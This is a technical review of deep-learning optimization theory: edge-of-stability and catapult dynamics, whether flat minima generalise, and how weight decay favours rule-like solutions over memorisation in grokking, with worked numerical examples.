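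A learning rate can be small enough to keep the sharpness below the limit throughout training, but training is then slow. In one comparison with cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, training took 3,700 steps at such a rate and 1,000 at a larger one. Cohen and colleagues found that standard networks trained on CIFAR-10 reached the edge of stability at every reasonable learning rate.

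### The catapult at the start of training

A network can also be too sharp for its learning rate from the first step, as the two-weight network was. In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) worked out what happens in this case for a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network has n hidden units with no activation function and is trained on one example, with input 1 and answer 0. Its output is f = (u·v)/√n, where u lists the hidden units' incoming weights and v their outgoing weights, and the loss is f²/2.

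The curvature that governs the steps is c = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, which equals the sharpness at a minimum. One step of gradient descent changes the output and the curvature as follows:

fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηcₜ + η²fₜ²/n) fₜ

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηcₜ − 4)

Both equations are exact. In a wide network n is large, so the terms with f²/n are tiny at first. What happens next depends on how the learning rate compares with the initial curvature c₀:

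- If η is below 2/c₀, the output shrinks towards the correct answer and the curvature hardly changes. The run ends near where it started.
- If η is between 2/c₀ and 4/c₀, the output grows, because the multiplier in the first equation is below −1. Eventually f² becomes comparable to n and the second equation starts to matter. Since ηc is below 4, the curvature falls. Once it has dropped below 2/η, the output shrinks and the run converges at a flatter minimum.
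- If η is above 4/c₀, the growing output raises the curvature, which makes the output grow even faster. The run diverges.

For c₀ = 2, the boundaries are at learning rates of 1 and 2. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the range between them the catapult phase. The catapult is over quickly because the number of steps it takes grows only with the logarithm of the network's width.

The same three phases appeared in their experiments with deeper networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss rose and fell again within ten steps, and the curvature ended below 2/η. The networks with ReLU activations tolerated larger learning rates than the simple model predicted, up to about 12/c₀. These experiments all used squared error. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) also finds a catapult with two classification losses, but only for networks without activation functions.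 It leaves open what theory would predict for networks that have them.

Lewkowycz and colleagues also found that networks in the catapult phase were more accurate after a fixed number of steps. That comparison favours large learning rates, since a network trained with small steps has moved less. They therefore repeated it with fewer steps at larger learning rates, so that learning rate times steps was the same for every run. A Wide ResNet, a type of image classifier, was still most accurate in the catapult phase. A simpler convolutional network was about equally accurate at every learning rate up to the maximum, and its accuracy was unrelated to the curvature.

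### How bouncing lowers the sharpness

The catapult happens once, at the start, whereas the edge of stability can last for most of training. In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explained why runs at the edge don't diverge.

When training moves the weights along a valley that gets narrower, bouncing between the walls pushes them back towards the wider end. At a distance d from the valley floor, the wall is about ½Sd² above the floor, where S is the sharpness, so at the same distance the wall is lower where the valley is wider. The downhill direction from either wall therefore points partly across the valley and partly along it, towards the wider end. The movement across the valley reverses with each bounce, but the push along it adds up because it has the same direction from both walls.

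In symbols, if the weights are displaced by d along the top eigenvector u, the gradient becomes

∇L + dSu + ½d²∇S

Here ∇L is the gradient on the valley floor and ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest. The last term also moves the weights towards lower sharpness at each step. A second-order approximation of the loss, which treats the valley as equally wide everywhere, leaves this term out.

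Let e be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Damian and colleagues derived two approximate equations:

dₜ₊₁ ≈ −(1 + ηeₜ) dₜ

eₜ₊₁ ≈ eₜ + η(α − ½βdₜ²)

The number α measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. Take η = 0.01, so that the limit is 200, and suppose that α = 100 and β = 2,000,000. The process then goes through four stages:

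1. While the weights are near the valley floor, the sharpness rises by about 1 per step until it passes 200.
2. Above 200, the bouncing grows. At a sharpness of 210, each bounce is 10% larger than the last.
3. Once d passes 0.01, the sharpness starts to fall. At d = 0.02 it drops by 3 per step.
4. Below 200, the bouncing dies down. At a sharpness of 190, each bounce is 10% smaller than the last, and eventually the sharpness begins to rise again.

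The equations have the same form as a standard predator-prey model, in which growth in one population eventually reverses the trend in the other. Over many cycles, training approximately follows the path of an algorithm that minimises the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η.

Damian and colleagues proved that their predictions track gradient descent closely under certain conditions. The proof requires that training keeps pushing the sharpness upwards and that only one eigenvalue is at the limit. They checked these conditions in standard networks but did not prove that every network meets them.

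A run doesn't have to end close to the limit, either. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved that gradient descent on one simple function ends with a sharpness just below 2/η, but they also note that in simple models such as matrix factorisation, the final sharpness is often much further below. In the two-weight network, for example, the final sharpness is 2.1 and the limit is 5.

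### From bouncing to a penalty on curvature

To see where a run is heading, it helps to average out the bounces. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, derived an equation for the averaged path, which they call the central flow. The sideways term in the gradient averages to zero, but the term with d² does not. With one eigenvalue at the limit, the averaged weights w follow

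dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where σ² is the average of d². Without the second term, this would be gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The second term acts as if someone had added a penalty on sharpness to the loss, although no such penalty appears in the training code.

The sharpness is observed to stay at 2/η, so the penalty must exactly cancel training's upward push on it, which requires σ² = 2α/β. In the numerical example this gives σ = 0.01, the same displacement at which the sharpness stopped rising. The bouncing raises the training loss above its value on the valley floor by an average of ½ × 200 × 0.01² = 0.01.

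The full version of the central flow handles any number of eigenvalues at the limit, and there are often several. In a small vision transformer trained at η = 0.01, the largest eigenvalue reached the limit of 200 at about step 2,900, and the second largest reached it about 700 steps later. The central flow followed the weights closely through both events, and it also gave accurate predictions for several other types of network.

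The central flow also separates two effects of the learning rate. A larger η speeds up training and shrinks the region of weights that training can pass through. Only the second effect changes the path, so while sharpness stays below the limit, training follows almost the same path at every learning rate.

The derivation is informal, and the predictions get worse at very large learning rates and after large spikes in the loss. It also assumes that the sharpness stays at the limit, so it can't explain why that happens. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, removes this assumption. The model tracks the centre of the bouncing, its direction and its size x. The size follows a simple rule:

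dx/dt = (S − 2/η) x

The bouncing grows when the sharpness is above the limit and shrinks when it is below. The centre moves according to the average of the gradients at the two ends of the bounce. These two rules are enough to produce the self-stabilising cycle, including the swings in sharpness when a run first reaches the edge. In its simplest form, the model takes only about three times as much compute as gradient descent.

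*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod that moves and changes length. Its equations give the 2/η limit and show how a run can bounce forever without moving to a flatter minimum. For example, the loss 3w² − ¼w⁴ for a single weight w has a minimum at zero with a curvature of 6, above the limit of 5 for η = 0.4. The gradient at w = 1 is 5, so the next step goes to 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1, and the following step returns to 1. The bouncing is stable because the curvature decreases away from the minimum. The large learning rate keeps the run from settling at the sharp minimum, but the run never leaves the valley.

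The original Rod Flow did not capture what happens when a run first reaches the edge. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, later corrected the error that caused this. They also showed that Rod Flow and the central flow follow from one formula. Rod Flow averages out only the back-and-forth of single steps, while the central flow also averages out the slower cycles of self-stabilisation.

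They extended both models to Adam and AdamW, including its weight decay. For these optimizers, the limit applies to the sharpness after Adam rescales each weight's step. Many of the modular arithmetic experiments used AdamW, so 2/η cannot be read as a limit on the ordinary sharpness of those networks.

### What mini-batch noise adds

The bouncing described so far comes from the step size alone. Cohen and colleagues report that with mini-batches, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally keep the sharpness lower, though it doesn't level off at any particular value.

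Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested whether the noise in SGD moves a run from one valley to another. They trained a network on MNIST using SGD with a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 50 images. At various points they copied the network and continued training the copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without the noise, each copy should slide to the bottom of its valley, so its endpoint shows which valley SGD had reached when the copy was made.

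Copies from later in training ended at flatter minima and had a lower test loss than copies from early in training. Yang and colleagues measured flatness using the ten largest eigenvalues of the Hessian rather than just the largest. They judged whether two copies had reached the same solution by comparing which test images each misclassified. All copies from after a certain point, which they call the freezing time, made nearly the same mistakes. In most settings, the freezing time came no later than the point at which the network reached perfect training accuracy.

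They then varied the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs for each combination. Noisier training, with a higher learning rate or smaller batches, froze later relative to its learning rate and ended at flatter minima. Changing the batch size doesn't change the full-batch limit of 2/η, so the noise must have an effect that this limit doesn't account for.

Yang and colleagues explain the result with a model of two equally deep valleys. SGD noise is stronger in steep directions, so it pushes a run out of the sharper valley more easily than out of the flatter one. As training continues, the barrier between the valleys grows and the noise weakens, until the run can no longer cross. Stronger noise delays this point, giving the run more time to end up in the flatter valley.

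The experiment is good evidence that SGD can move between solutions early in training, but its evidence on flatness is less clear. A ReLU network can scale one layer up and the next down without changing its outputs, just as x can grow while y shrinks in the two-weight network. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this rescaling accounts for part of the flattening after the noise is switched off. They argue that it affects all the copies similarly, so it wouldn't explain the differences between them. Test accuracy varied little across settings, although the best of the 20 runs tended to be more accurate when the noise was stronger.

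SGD can also lead to sharper minima, as Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, show in a model they can solve exactly. They start from an earlier result that SGD with a small learning rate behaves as if it were minimising

L + (η/4) × (average squared length of the mini-batch gradient)

Among solutions with the same loss, SGD therefore drifts towards those where the gradient varies least from batch to batch. These are not always the flattest solutions. Suppose a network has two outputs, and the training labels are much noisier for one than for the other. The noisy output causes most of the variation in the gradient, so SGD adjusts the weights to make that output less sensitive to them. This can make the other output more sensitive and increase the overall sharpness.

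Xu and colleagues analysed deep networks without activation functions, measuring sharpness as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. SGD finds the flattest solution when the noise is equal in all outputs but a sharper one when it is unequal, and the gap in sharpness has no upper bound. For a very deep network with two outputs, their formula implies that a tenfold difference in the standard deviation of the noise makes the solution about three times as sharp as the flattest one, and a hundredfold difference about 25 times as sharp. Sharpness also rose with unequal noise in their experiments on networks with activation functions, including transformers. The drift stopped when they switched a linear network to full-batch gradient descent.

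This may also explain why earlier theory suggested the opposite. Wu and colleagues describe results in which SGD with noisy answers, if it converges, must end at a flat minimum, where the sum of the eigenvalues has a limit proportional to 1/η. According to Xu and colleagues, earlier work on this kind of noise considered only networks with a single output, where the noise cannot be unequal.

The two studies from 2026 don't contradict each other, because Yang and colleagues studied jumps between valleys early in training, while Xu and colleagues studied which solution SGD drifts towards among those that fit equally well. This drift also requires answers that the network cannot fit exactly. If the network fits every example perfectly, every mini-batch gradient is zero, and the extra term no longer favours any solution over another. On a clean task like modular addition, the drift should therefore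 fade as the fit becomes exact. Xu and colleagues' theory also assumes a small learning rate, and they say that the drift towards sharp solutions could be much weaker at very large ones.

### How much of the premise holds

The part of the first premise that has been proved is that full-batch gradient descent with a constant learning rate η cannot, outside exceptional cases, converge to a minimum with sharpness above 2/η. The proof does not guarantee that the run will find a flatter minimum. The run might instead diverge or bounce around the sharp one indefinitely.

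There is very strong empirical evidence that neural networks usually continue training at the limit. The theory of self-stabilisation explains how this happens, but it assumes that training keeps raising the sharpness, and there is still no general explanation for that rise.

Cohen and colleagues also found that sharpness rose less in wide networks, in shallow ones and on easy tasks. If the sharpness never gets near 2/η, changing the learning rate has little effect on where full-batch training ends up. Many grokking experiments use small networks on simple tasks, so it would be wrong to assume, without measuring the sharpness, that they reach the edge of stability.

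Sharpness also depends on the loss function. With cross-entropy, it usually falls at the end of training for a reason unrelated to the step size. Suppose a network scores the right one of two answers higher by a margin of m. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its curvature with respect to the margin is about 0.1 at m = 2 but only about 0.00005 at m = 10. A network can therefore reach a flat region by becoming more confident about its training examples, including those it has memorised.

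Even where the limit applies, it restricts the weights rather than the function they compute. In the two-weight network, every function that fits the training example was still available at a learning rate of 0.4. Large steps would favour rules over memorisation only if the weights that memorise were sharp however they were scaled, or at least sharper than the flattest weights that implement the rule.

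## Does a flatter solution generalise better?

Large steps keep training away from some sharp minima, but this only helps against memorising if flatter minima give better answers on new examples. People use the premise about flatness to mean three different things:

- Flatness correlates with generalisation: among trained networks, the flatter ones tend to do better on held-out examples.
- Flatness causes generalisation: making a network flatter, by whatever method, makes it more accurate.
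- Flatness marks a rule-like solution: a flat network has found the shared structure in its data, and a sharp one has memorised.

A change in training might lead a network to a flatter solution and higher accuracy without the flatness causing the improvement. Accuracy can also improve without the network learning a rule.

### Why flatness might help

The training loss and the test loss average over different examples, so their surfaces differ slightly. If the test surface is the training surface shifted a little sideways, the trained weights sit slightly away from the test surface's minimum. This raises the test loss much more in a steep valley than in a flat one. However, the two surfaces may differ by more than a shift, and the shift may vary in size between minima.

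The PAC-Bayes argument (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") doesn't need these assumptions. In a simple version, it has four steps:

1. Before looking at the data, choose a random distribution of weights, such as a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation s for each weight.
2. Train the network, then add random noise with the same standard deviation s to every trained weight.
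3. Calculate how far the noisy trained weights have moved from the distribution chosen at the start. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here equals ‖θ‖²/(2s²).
4. Apply a theorem for losses between 0 and 1. With n training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

average test loss ≤ average training loss + √[(‖θ‖²/(2s²) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

Both averages are over the noise. Flatness matters because noise raises the training loss at a minimum by about ½s² times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. A flat minimum, where this sum is small, can therefore tolerate a larger s, which makes the last term smaller. For example, with n = 10,000, ‖θ‖² = 20 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.22 if the network still fits its training data with s = 0.1. If the network can only tolerate s = 0.01, the last term is 2.2, and the bound guarantees nothing because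 the loss can't exceed 1.

The guarantee depends on the size of the weights as well as the flatness. With ‖θ‖² = 2,000, even the network that tolerates s = 0.1 gets a useless bound of 2.2. The guarantee is also only for the noisy network, not the trained one. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) points out that, in the setting it studies, bounds that cover every minimum of a given flatness guarantee nothing unless the minima are flat enough.

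In some restricted settings, theorists have proved much more. One is low-rank matrix recovery, which means reconstructing a table of numbers built from a few underlying patterns. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, cite a proof that minimising the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues selects the true table, so here the flat solution really is the rule. Another setting is a two-layer ReLU network with one input number and squared error. To pass through noisy data points, its output has to bend sharply between them, and low sharpness limits how much it can bend. Flat solutions therefore cannot overfit, according to earlier work that Qiao and Wang (2025) build on in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*

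### The same function at any sharpness

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raises the best-known objection. It shows that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make the network as sharp as you like without changing its outputs.

Take one hidden unit with an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2. For an input of 4, the network outputs 2 × max(0, 0.5 × 4) = 4. Now multiply the incoming weight by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10. The output is 0.2 × max(0, 5 × 4), which is still 4, and the two networks agree on every other input too. If the only training example is the input 4 with the answer 4, and the loss is half the squared error, the curvatures are:

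| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight | 0.5 | 5 |
| Outgoing weight | 2 | 0.2 |
| Curvature for the incoming weight | 64 | 0.64 |
| Curvature for the outgoing weight | 4 | 400 |
| Sharpness | 68 | About 401 |
| Scale-invariant sharpness | 32 | 32 |

The same thing happens with whole layers. Multiplying one layer by α and dividing the next by α divides the first layer's curvatures by α² and multiplies the second layer's by α². Every network that generalises well therefore has extremely sharp copies that generalise equally well.

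Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined flatness as the size of the region where the loss stays nearly constant. Dinh and colleagues proved that in these networks the region around every minimum has infinite volume, because it includes an endless series of rescaled copies, so all minima are equally flat by this definition.

The objection shows that sharp minima can generalise, but not that flat ones can fail to generalise. Qiao and Wang note that rescaling can't make a sharp solution arbitrarily flat. In the example, the flattest copy has both weights equal to 1 and a sharpness of 32.

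One reply is to measure sharpness so that it doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. Researchers move each weight in proportion to its size, instead of moving every weight by the same amount. A 1% change to the outgoing weight has the same effect on the output whether the weight is 2 or 0.2. This amounts to multiplying each entry Hᵢⱼ of the Hessian by |θᵢ||θⱼ| before finding the largest eigenvalue, which gives the last row of the table. For the same purpose, *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures a change in the weights by how much it changes the network's predictions.

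Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, reply that weight decay stops training from reaching the rescaled copies. In the example, rescaling raises the sum of the squared weights from 4.25 to about 25, so weight decay would pull the weights back. They propose measuring flatness by the Hessian's soft rank, which is the sum of h/(h + λ) over all eigenvalues h, where λ is the weight decay. With λ = 0.01, an eigenvalue of 1 contributes 0.99 and an eigenvalue of 100 contributes 0.9999, so the soft rank depends mostly on how many directions are curved and little on how sharply they curve.

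Shoham and colleagues proved that if a network's confidence matches how often it is right, and some further conditions hold, the expected gap between its test and training loss approaches the soft rank divided by the number of examples. But they conclude that nobody can estimate the gap from training data alone if the network has overfitted and makes confident mistakes. Many memorising networks fit that description, so the soft rank is least useful for the networks that matter most to this question.

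### Do flatter networks do better on new examples?

Early evidence for a correlation between flatness and generalisation was good. Keskar and colleagues reported in 2017 that SGD with large batches found sharper minima, which generalised worse. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation across a large set of image classifiers. These studies mostly used fairly simple networks and small images.

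Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested the correlation in larger networks, using scale-invariant measures. They would have counted either of two results as support: test error rising with sharpness, or the flattest networks generalising well even if some sharp ones did too. They found neither in any of their three main comparisons:

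- They compared 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, and the flattest networks tended to have the highest errors on one of the measures.
- They compared 72 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, most of them trained further on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not predict which made the fewest errors on ImageNet. On drawings and other unusual images, the flatter networks did worse.
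- They compared 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed. All were about equally good at judging whether one sentence follows from another. They differed widely on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. On one part of it, errors ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation with sharpness was never above 0.04.

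The BERT result is directly relevant to whether a network learns a rule, because HANS distinguishes networks that use sentence structure from those that use a shortcut. Measuring sharpness did not distinguish them.

The CLIP result shows how a third factor, the learning rate, can produce a correlation between flatness and worse performance on unusual images. Larger learning rates made the networks flatter but also changed more of what CLIP had already learned, which hurt its performance on those images.

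Learning rates also explain part of what Andriushchenko and colleagues saw when they trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. In both types, networks trained with higher learning rates tended to be less sharp. Among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation, flatter ones clearly generalised better. Across all the convolutional networks, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the researchers first put the networks' outputs on a common scale. For the transformers, it fell as low as −0.68, meaning that sharper networks tended to have lower test errors.

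They also showed, in a very simple linear model, that no single measure of sharpness works for every data set. One scale-invariant measure in that model equals the sum of the coefficients' sizes, and another equals the largest size. Coefficients of (2, 0, 0) score 2 on both measures, while (1, 1, 1) scores 3 on the first and 1 on the second. The sum is the better guide to generalisation if only a few inputs matter, and the maximum is better if they all do.

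The correlations may also be weak because, as the PAC-Bayes argument suggests, sharpness is only informative together with a measure of the network's size or complexity. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 such combinations. They took pairs of well-trained networks in which one was both flatter and less complex, and counted how often that network still had the larger gap between test and training loss. By chance, this would happen in about half the pairs.

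For one convolutional network, ResNet18 without normalisation layers, the combination of ordinary curvature and weight size was wrong in 49.5% of pairs. Measuring sharpness with much larger disturbances, by adding random noise with a standard deviation of half each weight's size, reduced the error rate to 3.4%. There were similar improvements in many other settings. For a wider network without normalisation, though, even the best combinations were wrong in about 30% of pairs.

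This is the best recent evidence for a correlation, but it gives only limited support to the argument about learning rates. The 2/η limit applies to the curvature at the minimum, while the measure that worked so well depends on the loss much further away. The choice of sharpness measure also mattered much less when Cheng and colleagues measured complexity by the size of a network's outputs. Large outputs mean high confidence, and confident mistakes raise the test loss, so part of this result may be about overconfidence rather than the number of wrong answers.

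Tuci and colleagues question whether the sharpness of a single point is the right measure. At the edge of stability, training may keep moving around a region without settling, and each step stretches small differences between two runs in some directions and shrinks them in others. They use the balance of stretching and shrinking to calculate a "sharpness dimension" for the region, and prove a bound on the worst generalisation gap within it. The bound depends on all the eigenvalues, so networks with the same sharpness can have different bounds.

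### Changing the sharpness on purpose

Researchers can test whether flatness causes generalisation by changing something that lowers sharpness and seeing whether test accuracy rises. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023) did this in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*. They stopped every run at 99% training accuracy, so differences in training progress can't explain much of the result.

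One of their methods, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), aims directly for flat minima. At each update, SAM takes a trial step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. They also tested batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activity across the mini-batch. The dropout tests used a small network trained on pictures of clothing, and the other results below are for VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10.

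| Change | Sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger learning rate, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Larger learning rate, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Larger learning rate and batch size in proportion, small batches | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Stronger SAM, small batches | Falls | Rises |
| Stronger SAM, large batches | Falls | Falls slightly |
| Very strong dropout | Falls | Falls |
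| Adding batch normalisation | Stays about the same | Falls at small learning rates, rises at large ones |

Larger learning rates made the networks flatter at every batch size, but the gain in accuracy faded as batches grew. If flatness were the reason for the gain, it should have helped with large batches too. The noise in small batches is a more likely reason, although these experiments don't isolate it. Huang and Deng cite SGD's tendency to find flatter minima than full-batch training as support for the link between flatness and generalisation. But Kaur and colleagues also found small-batch runs that were much more accurate than large-batch runs with similar sharpness.

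This evidence has some limits. The harm from very strong dropout may outweigh a real benefit from flatness. In networks with batch normalisation, larger learning rates and SAM improved accuracy even with large batches. The results also cover only the largest eigenvalue, which changes when the layers are rescaled.

Theory also shows that flatness alone can't guarantee generalisation. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026) studied convex problems, where the loss surface has a single valley. Even under a very strict definition of flatness, in which the training loss must be exactly zero everywhere within some distance of the solution, they constructed a problem where a flat minimum does badly on new data while a sharp one does as well as possible. A solution can be flat because moving the weights in a certain direction doesn't affect any training example,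 but moving far in that direction may ruin the answers to new examples that it does affect.

Schliserman and colleagues also proved that methods designed to find flat minima can fail. One method, which follows the gradient at the nearby point with the highest loss, can converge to a flat minimum that generalises badly. SAM, an approximation of this method that needs less computation, can end up at a sharp minimum or at one that generalises badly, in problems where ordinary gradient descent is known to generalise well. They built these examples to make the methods fail, so the examples don't show how often SAM fails in practice.

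### Flat minima that fail on longer sequences

The most direct evidence against the claim about learning rates comes from *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026). The paper compares solutions that agree on every sequence up to the training length and differ only on longer ones. At the edge of stability, larger learning rates led to flatter minima that did worse on the longer sequences.

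They used a linear recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory h. At step k it receives an observation yₖ, updates its memory and predicts the next observation:

hₖ₊₁ = W₁hₖ + W₂yₖ

ŷₖ₊₁ = W₃hₖ₊₁

The memory starts at zero, so the prediction is a weighted sum of everything the network has seen. The weight on the observation from i steps before the latest one is

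Mᵢ = W₃W₁ⁱW₂

For training sequences of length T, the training loss depends only on the coefficients M₀ to M_(T−1). The memory held 128 numbers, enough to store a whole training sequence, so the network could give these coefficients any values. Only one set of values minimises the training loss, so all solutions that reach the minimum make the same predictions up to length T, but they can differ in their later coefficients.

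In an invented example, the training length is 2 and each observation is one number. Network A has Mᵢ = 0.5ⁱ. Network B's memory is the sum of a part that doubles at every step and a part that vanishes after one step, and its first two coefficients are the same as Network A's.

| Steps back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Network B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 256 |

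No sequence of the training length can tell A from B, but on longer sequences B's predictions soon become absurd.

Kamber and Parhi generated their data from a simple linear system with noise. They trained on 16,384 sequences, with training lengths of 4, 8 and 16, and tested on 4,096 other sequences of up to 10,000 steps. All runs started from the same weights and used full-batch gradient descent with a constant learning rate. They trained each run until its loss was within about 0.0000001 of the lowest possible value, which they could calculate exactly. This makes the comparison unusually fair, because all the runs that reached this point had almost the same loss.

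At learning rates of 0.016 and 0.017, the runs did not reach the edge of stability, and their predictions on long sequences were close to the best possible. In every run that did reach it, the error on long sequences either settled at a higher level or grew without limit, and larger learning rates made this worse. The sharpness of these runs stayed close to 2/η, so the runs with larger learning rates had also found flatter minima. A normal test on new sequences of the training length would have shown almost no difference between the solutions.

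The difference lies in the spectral radius of W₁, the size of its largest eigenvalue. This measure leaves out parts of the memory that the input can't reach or that don't affect the output. The network multiplies its memory by W₁ at every step, so after 100 steps the influence of an old observation shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size if the spectral radius is 0.9, and grows to about 130 times that size if the radius is 1.05. At the edge of stability, larger learning rates led to solutions with a larger spectral radius.

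It is not yet clear why. Multiplying W₂ by a number and dividing W₃ by it can make any of these solutions as sharp as you like, so a large radius doesn't guarantee a flat solution. Kamber and Parhi suggest looking at the flattest solution for each radius. Suppose the flattest solution with a radius of 0.9 has a sharpness of 110, and the flattest with a radius of 1.1 has a sharpness of 80. At η = 0.02, the limit is 100, so gradient descent could settle at the second solution but not at any with a radius of 0.9. Kamber and Parhi derived an exact formula for the sharpness of these solutions, but they have not proved that the minimum sharpness falls as the radius grows. If it does, the stability limit itself rules out the solutions that work on long sequences.

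Their result is the opposite of what Anil and colleagues found in transformers in 2022, where larger learning rates improved performance on sequences longer than those in training. Both results can be right, because a transformer looks back at earlier inputs directly instead of multiplying one memory by the same matrix at every step, so it has no spectral radius of this kind. The recurrent network was also linear, had a single layer and was trained without mini-batches. The experiment is strong evidence that large learning rates don't always help a network learn a rule, but it doesn't show which effect is more common.

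### Flat solutions that memorise

With the logistic loss, the two-answer version of cross-entropy, a network that memorises its training labels can still be flat, so flatness doesn't show that a network has learned a rule. Qiao and Wang took n evenly spaced inputs with any labels, including random ones, and constructed a network that fits every label with a margin of γ. They proved that its sharpness is at most a constant times (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). For 10 inputs and a margin of 20, that is about 0.000004 times the constant.

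With squared error, fitting noise always makes the same kind of network sharp, so a flat solution can't memorise it. With logistic loss, flatness only limits how much the function can bend where the network is uncertain. Qiao and Wang also proved a limit on overfitting when the weights are small. Small weights, rather than flatness, rule out the extremely confident solutions that memorise the noise and are still flat.

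Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested the same question on modular addition by training small transformers on 30% of the number pairs, using full-batch AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001. SAM without weight decay produced by far the flattest networks, but none of its 180 runs generalised. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, 99% generalised, whether or not they used SAM. In one setting, the networks trained with weight decay were about 80 times as sharp as those trained with the weakest SAM.

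Part of that difference probably comes from confidence, since these experiments used cross-entropy and weight decay keeps a network's outputs from growing. The results show clearly that flatness is not enough for generalisation, but they are weaker evidence against Han and colleagues' 2025 claim that flatness is necessary. Han and colleagues used a different measure, in which a lower score means a flatter network. In the same setting, networks trained with weight decay scored about 9, close to those trained with the weakest SAM, while networks trained with neither scored about 48. These scores varied a lot from run to run, and Harwani objects that they also change with confidence.

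When combined with weight decay, SAM cut the number of epochs before generalisation by up to a factor of four. Each SAM update needs two gradient calculations, so it reduced computation by at most about a factor of two.

Harwani also constructed a memorising and a rule-like solution to the same task. Each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the first two. The memorising network has one hidden unit for each training example. The rule-like network needs only four units, one for each combination of the first two numbers. With ten numbers per input, 100 training examples and all units at the same simple scale, they compare as follows:

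| | Memorising network | Rule-like network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 100 | 4 |
| Sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues | 12 | 12 |
| Sharpness (largest eigenvalue) | 0.12 | At least 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 9,200 | 16 |

The two solutions are equally flat when measured by the sum of the eigenvalues, but the memorising network is much flatter when measured by the largest eigenvalue. Changing one of its units affects a single training example, whereas changing a unit in the rule-like network affects about a quarter of them. Rescaling the rule-like network's four units can't bring their sharpness below about 0.87. Raising the learning rate would therefore rule out this version of the rule before it ruled out the memorising network, while weight decay would strongly favour the rule.

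## How weight decay favours solutions that need less weight

In Harwani's comparison, the rule-like network was sharper than the memorising one but needed far less weight. Its squared weights added up to 16, against 9,200 for the memorising network. The third premise is that weight decay favours the rule when the rule needs less weight than memorising.

### The price of memorising

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues worked out when weight decay should favour solutions that need less weight. A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and picks the answer with the highest score. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the right answer's logit rises further above the others, even when the network already gets every training example right. The loss therefore pushes the weights up while weight decay pushes them down. Varma and colleagues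 call a part of the network that computes answers a "circuit", and call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. When the two effects balance, the efficient circuits end up stronger.

The cost of memorising therefore grows with the training set, while the cost of the rule stays the same. Suppose that giving the right answers a certain lead takes 1 unit of squared weight per example for memorising, and 60 units in total for the rule:

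| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of the rule | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 60 | Memorising |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | Neither |
| 100 | 100 | 60 | The rule |

The critical dataset size here is 60. With fewer examples, weight decay actually favours memorising.

Doubling λ doubles the penalty on both solutions, so it doesn't change which one has the smaller penalty. The theory therefore predicts that the strength of weight decay affects how soon a network generalises but not the critical dataset size. This is a weaker claim than the popular one that stronger weight decay makes a network more likely to learn the rule.

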